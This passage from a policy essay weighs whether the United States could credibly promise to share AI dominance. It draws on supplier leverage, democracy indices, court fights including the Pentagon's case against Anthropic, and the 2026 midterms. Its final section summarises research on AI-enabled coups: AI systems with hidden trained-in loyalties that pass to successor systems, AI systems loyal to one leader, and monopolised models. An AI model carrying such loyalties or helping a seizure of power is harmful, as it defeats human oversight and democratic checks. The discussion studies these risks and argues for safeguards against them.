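| Minerals | China, which refines about 90 percent of rare earths and almost all gallium | AI could find ore and substitutes, but mines and refineries are slow to build |
| Military bases | Japan, Germany, Australia, Denmark (in Greenland) and others | Satellites and long-range autonomous weapons could replace some bases |
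| Customers | Most of the world; about half of Alphabet's revenue comes from outside the United States | AI companies could sell more to each other and less to the public |

Nobody can date these changes with much confidence. ASML shipped its first prototypes of the most advanced type of lithography machine in 2006, but chipmakers didn't start using such machines for mass production until 2019. AI might shorten the research, but someone would still have to polish the mirrors, build the factories and test the machines. Drago and Laine expect robots to be the main limit on how fast AI transforms the physical world. If they are wrong, and AI systems can soon run factories that build more factories, the replacement times could be much shorter.

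Customers may matter least in the long run. Drago and Laine imagine an economy in which companies trade mostly with each other and with governments, and ordinary consumers hardly matter. Foreign buyers would then lose their influence for the same reason American buyers would.

Threats to withhold supplies have worked recently. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths during a trade dispute with the United States, and some carmakers outside China had to halt production. That autumn the United States cut some of its tariffs and suspended a new export rule for a year, while China suspended its latest restrictions. China had no vote in American elections and no allies in Congress, but it obtained these concessions because American factories needed its rare-earth magnets.

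### Which leverage would last longer

Allies' leverage might outlast the influence of American citizens because AI is likely to replace office workers before it replaces mines or the workers who polish mirrors for chipmaking machines. An AI company could stop needing most of its staff while still buying every machine the Dutch company ASML could sell it. Allied governments would also be better placed than voters to enforce a promise. The Dutch government would know at once if promised deliveries had stopped, and it could respond without waiting for an election. A president might pressure American judges and legislators but could not dismiss the Dutch cabinet.

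An embargo on machines, however, would not switch off the chips already in American data centres. Suppose those chips stay useful for five years and the United States needs eight years to build its own supply chain. It would then be short of chips for three years. If AI cut the eight years to four, it would never run short. An embargo would still stop American computing power from growing, which would matter a great deal while a rival was close behind. With no rival left, Washington could wait until its own supply chain was ready.

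The United States can also put pressure on its foreign suppliers, as it did on Britain over uranium. It has leverage over ASML, for example, which makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego. A country that cut off the United States would hurt its own exporters, so its government might settle for less than it was originally promised. But American elections take place every two years whether or not voters have anything to withhold. If AI replaced foreign suppliers quickly but changed politics slowly, domestic checks would outlast foreign ones.

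Suppliers' leverage would work on an autocracy as well as on a democracy, but its strength depends on how much the country leading in AI relies on them. The United States may therefore make more credible promises than China for reasons that have little to do with its constitution. American export controls have pushed China to develop its own lithography machines and chips. If China took the lead anyway, it would probably have built much of its own supply chain, and foreign chipmakers would have little to withhold from it. An American lead would depend on machines and chips from allies, at least at first.

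Only countries that make something the AI leader needs have this leverage, and they would probably bargain for themselves. The Netherlands and Japan could demand early models or a share of the income, and might accept a deal that left out everyone else. Without such leverage, Kenya would have to rely on Americans to make their government keep its word. A valuable resource also would not guarantee that ordinary people benefited. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion in the ground, yet 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

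## Democracy indices and court records: are the checks weakening?

American courts, legislators and voters can protect a country like Kenya only if they can still check their government when a payment falls due, perhaps 20 years after the promise. A foreign government therefore has to judge how American institutions are likely to change as well as how they work today.

### How elected leaders weaken the checks on them

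In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) notes that military coups and cases of presidents suspending the constitution have become rarer since the Cold War. A slower method, which she calls executive aggrandizement, has become more common. Elected leaders weaken, one by one, the bodies that limit their power. They use legal channels, such as a referendum or an act of parliament, so they can present each change as what the people voted for.

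Turkey is one of Bermeo's main cases. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won a large victory in 2002. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the board that disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts.

Turkey's weakened checks later affected its treaty partners. In 2011 the Turkish parliament unanimously approved the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women. In March 2021 Erdoğan withdrew from it by decree. Opponents argued that only parliament could withdraw, but Turkey's highest administrative court rejected their challenge in 2022. A partner looking at Turkey's institutions in 2011 would have had good reason to think the commitment safe.

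Executive aggrandizement also gives foreign governments no obvious moment to react. If soldiers seized the White House, the Dutch government would know its agreements were in danger. It would find it much harder to decide which change to court appointments justified withholding chip-making machines.

### What the indices show

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate features of a country's politics, such as whether the legislature would investigate illegal acts by the executive. Usually five or more experts rate each question. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines measures of election quality, civil liberties, and the limits that courts and legislators place on the executive.

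The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on this index in 2025, and from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). A decline of that size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly observations across all countries since 1789 show a larger drop, according to a V-Dem statement on the data.

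Congress accounts for much of the decline. The score for legislative limits on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in more than a century, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Martin's case for trusting democracies rests on legislatures, and Congress is the part of the American system that weakened most.

Other indices recorded a much smaller decline. Pew Research Center has collected the scores.

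| Index | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | −24% |
| Freedom House, Freedom in the World | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | −4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit, Democracy Index | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | −3% |

Part of the gap comes from the indices' different formulas. Freedom House, an American non-profit, adds up points for many separate rights, most of which Americans kept. V-Dem partly multiplies its score for elections and free expression by its score for checks and liberties, so a country that slips on both falls further on the combined index than on either part. The United States fell 12 percent on V-Dem's electoral index and 24 percent on the combined one.

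Freedom House still classes the United States as "Free", but its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the country its lowest score in two decades, 12 points below its 2005 score. Freedom House's new quarterly review, the *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), rates government accountability and media freedom as matters of "serious concern".

American political scientists see a partial recovery in US democracy. In Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 568 of them gave it an average rating of 60 out of 100 in July 2026, up from 53 in April 2025 but below the 67 of November 2024. Recent ratings for Poland and Mexico were similar, while Britain got 83. Only 3 percent of the experts thought the United States had both fair elections and strong checks on those in power. 55 percent thought it had fair elections with moderate checks, and 41 percent thought it had tilted elections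 with weak checks.

The same experts forecast a 2032 rating of 72 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Trump-endorsed Republican does. These forecasts are one measure of the type-shift problem. A government weighing an American promise today faces a country that could resemble either a healthy democracy or an illiberal one within six years, depending on one election.

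Among other countries that matter for AI, China is close to the bottom of V-Dem's index. South Korea, which makes most of the world's advanced memory chips, improved significantly in 2025. Britain joined the list of countries in decline. The United States is still far more democratic than China on all of these measures, so the gap that would make a democracy's promises more credible has narrowed but not closed.

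### Whether the experts are too gloomy

Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged this kind of evidence in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at countable measures, such as how often governments lose elections, how often leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are in prison, and found little sign that the world had become less democratic over the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have marked countries down because the news had become more alarming or their own standards had risen. They did not deny that particular countries had declined.

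Members of the V-Dem project, led by Carl Henrik Knutsen, replied that such counts miss executive aggrandizement almost by design. A leader who controls the courts and television stations can win elections without stuffing ballot boxes, and doesn't need to jail many journalists if the rest keep quiet. They also tested whether their experts had grown more pessimistic in general and found little evidence of it.

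The reply is persuasive about Turkey but leaves some doubt about the size of the American drop. V-Dem's uncertainty range for the United States in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, well below the 2024 score, so random disagreement among the experts cannot explain the fall. But that range would not reveal a mistake most of them shared. Bright Line Watch, for example, corrects its experts' forecasts for what it calls their record of excess pessimism. V-Dem also rates elections only in years that have one, so its 2025 score does not reflect the midterms of November 2026.

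The outcomes of particular disputes depend less on impressions than democracy indices do. Recent disputes over foreign aid, tariffs and military AI each tested whether anyone could stop the president, and how soon.

### Foreign aid that Congress had approved

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump froze foreign aid for 90 days, although Congress had already approved the money. Contractors and charities sued. In February a federal judge, Amir Ali, ordered payments to resume. On 5 March, six weeks after the freeze, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let stand Ali's order to pay about $2 billion for work already done. Five days later the administration announced that it had cancelled 83 percent of the programmes of USAID, the main aid agency.

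In July Congress cancelled about $8 billion of aid at Trump's request. At the end of August Trump told Congress that he would not spend another $4.9 billion, so late in the budget year that the money would lapse before Congress had to respond. Judge Ali ordered the administration to spend it. On 26 September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion, finding provisionally that the law on withheld funds probably does not allow aid groups to sue. That law gives the power to sue to the head of Congress's audit office, who had not used it.

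The courts protected organisations with unpaid invoices, but the people they served, such as families in Khartoum, had no claim that an American court would hear. Within weeks of the cuts, aid groups reported that more than 1,100 communal kitchens had closed in Sudan. A modelling study in *The Lancet* projected that cuts on this scale would cause 14 million additional deaths by 2030, assuming that nobody else fills the gap.

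A law on sharing AI income could avoid some of these weaknesses by funding the payments without an annual vote and giving recipients an explicit right to sue. Putting an independent agency in charge would now help less, because the Supreme Court struck down legal protections for the heads of such agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*. At least three-quarters of Bright Line Watch's experts called that decision a threat to democracy.

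### Tariffs under emergency powers

In February 2025 Trump used a 1977 law on national emergencies to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, and in April he extended them to almost every country. American importers and several states sued. A trade court ruled against the tariffs in May and an appeals court did the same in August, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs.

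According to Nord and colleagues, the president called the justices "fools" and imposed a new 10 percent global tariff under a different law. That law allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them. So the administration gave up the power the court had denied it and used a weaker one to achieve some of the same effects.

This check was much stronger than the one on aid, though it came ten and a half months after the April tariffs. It was probably stronger because American companies owed the tariffs, could show a loss in dollars and had a clear right to sue. This supports the earlier point that foreign recipients are safer if a default would also cost Americans money.

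The delay also hurt other countries in ways the court could not undo. While the tariffs were in force in 2025, Japan agreed to finance $550 billion of investment in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs, and the ruling did not cancel that agreement. A dominant state could win large concessions during a ten-month delay like this one.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. On 3 March he declared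 Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. DW reported that she found the government was free to stop buying Claude but seemed to be punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the company's right to free speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports a further ruling against the Pentagon in August. In Washington, an appeals court declined in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

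MeriTalk reported that after the April decision, Anthropic could work for other government agencies but not the Pentagon, and defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. The first court had acted 23 days after Hegseth's declaration, while the second took almost seven months to reach a final decision.

A ruling for the government does not mean that the check failed. Two of the three judges in Washington thought the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk, and there is a democratic argument that elected officials and the law, rather than a supplier's contract, should limit the armed forces. But the case shows that a company's own commitments offer little assurance if the government objects to them. If an American company promised foreign customers access to its models, a future administration might put similar pressure on it.

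### What the midterm elections changed

On 3 November 2026, voters ended Republican control of Congress. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026) and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44 from January (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January*, 2026).

Interviewed in Sides and Lee's *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (2026), the political scientist Frances Lee thinks her prediction of a normal midterm was too cautious. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century. Republicans in North Carolina had redrawn the state's districts to win 11 of its 14 seats, but Democrats looked likely to take 10. Trump had said he would accept only "honest" results, and he accepted the midterm results. The economist Chika Okafor is less reassured,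 and argues in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America’s Democracy* (2026) that American democracy "remains in the red".

From January the president's opponents will run the committees, issue subpoenas and write the spending bills, and they can reject his nominees. They still can't override his veto to make him carry out a policy he dislikes. That takes 290 votes in the House, where they are 32 short, and 67 in the Senate, where they are 11 short. They could sue as a chamber over withheld money, which is closer to what Justice Powell asked for in the Taiwan treaty case than a lawsuit by a few members.

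Elections are also slow. Almost two years will have passed between the aid freeze and the first day of the new Congress.

Lee attributes the result mainly to the cost of living and the war with Iran. Nothing suggests that many people voted to punish the president for stopping foreign aid. The vote still helps foreigners because it restored a check on the executive, but this protection works only when a president is unpopular for other reasons. AI dominance might raise incomes and make the president popular. The opposition would then be least likely to win Congress when the government had the most to gain from breaking its promise.

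### Whether declining democracies break more promises

No published study appears to test whether countries in democratic decline break more of their international commitments. The closest evidence is Leeds's finding that states were more likely to violate alliances after their way of making policy had changed. That finding covers several kinds of change, including moves towards democracy, so it cannot show the effect of democratic decline alone. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that populism does not generally predict withdrawal from international organisations.

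Turkey and Poland have each broken some international commitments and kept others. Besides leaving the Istanbul Convention, Turkey has kept the philanthropist Osman Kavala in prison despite a binding judgment by the European Court of Human Rights. But it has stayed in NATO and continued to apply the 1936 treaty on passage through its straits. Poland's previous government defied the EU's top court over the independence of Polish judges, and the court fined it €1 million a day in 2021. That government still kept its defence commitments and spent more on them. Leaders who were gathering power at home seem to have broken the promises that limited their power there. A promise to share AI income would probably not limit such a leader much, but a foreign veto over how the government used its AI certainly would.

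A proper test would be difficult because withdrawals are rare. V-Dem counts 44 of 179 countries as becoming more autocratic. Suppose there are 35 withdrawals in ten years. About 9 would come from those 44 countries if becoming more autocratic made no difference, and about 14 would if it doubled the rate of withdrawal. With numbers that small, researchers would miss a doubling about half the time.

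### Taking power without soldiers or officials

Courts and elections also depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got into the building and voted the decree down within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it noted that soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly, which helped parliament act in time.

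In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could remove this obstacle for anyone trying to seize power, whether a head of government or a company's chief executive. They identify three dangers:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone.
- Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a system that others trust. If that system then helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.
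- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons that nobody else could match.

Even an established democracy would be vulnerable, so by the time the United States had to keep a promise to share AI dominance, voters might be unable to remove its government. The recipients would then, in effect, be relying on a dictator.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train their systems to refuse to help with a seizure of power, have outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and publish what the systems can do and what rules they follow. They also propose that no single person be able to direct an army of AI systems, that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that several independent groups have access to the strongest systems, so that none has a monopoly.

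Nobody has seen a coup of this kind, and there are good reasons to doubt that one is near. Drones cannot yet hold a city, and the United States has about 1.3 million people in its active armed forces. Rival companies, state governments and other countries would have their own AI to resist with. The argument is strongest if one group gets far ahead of everyone else very quickly, which is also when a promise to share dominance would matter.

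The safeguards also have weak points. Spreading access to the strongest systems makes it easier for someone to misuse or steal them. An AI system that refuses unlawful orders needs a way to tell which orders are unlawful, and American judges took ten and a half months to settle whether the tariffs were lawful, then split six to three. Until the courts ruled, the government's own lawyers would decide, as they did over the air strikes in Libya. A government can also press its suppliers to drop their restrictions. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal, so a company that holds out may lose the contract without preventing the use it objected to. A law passed by Congress would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, but the president could veto it.
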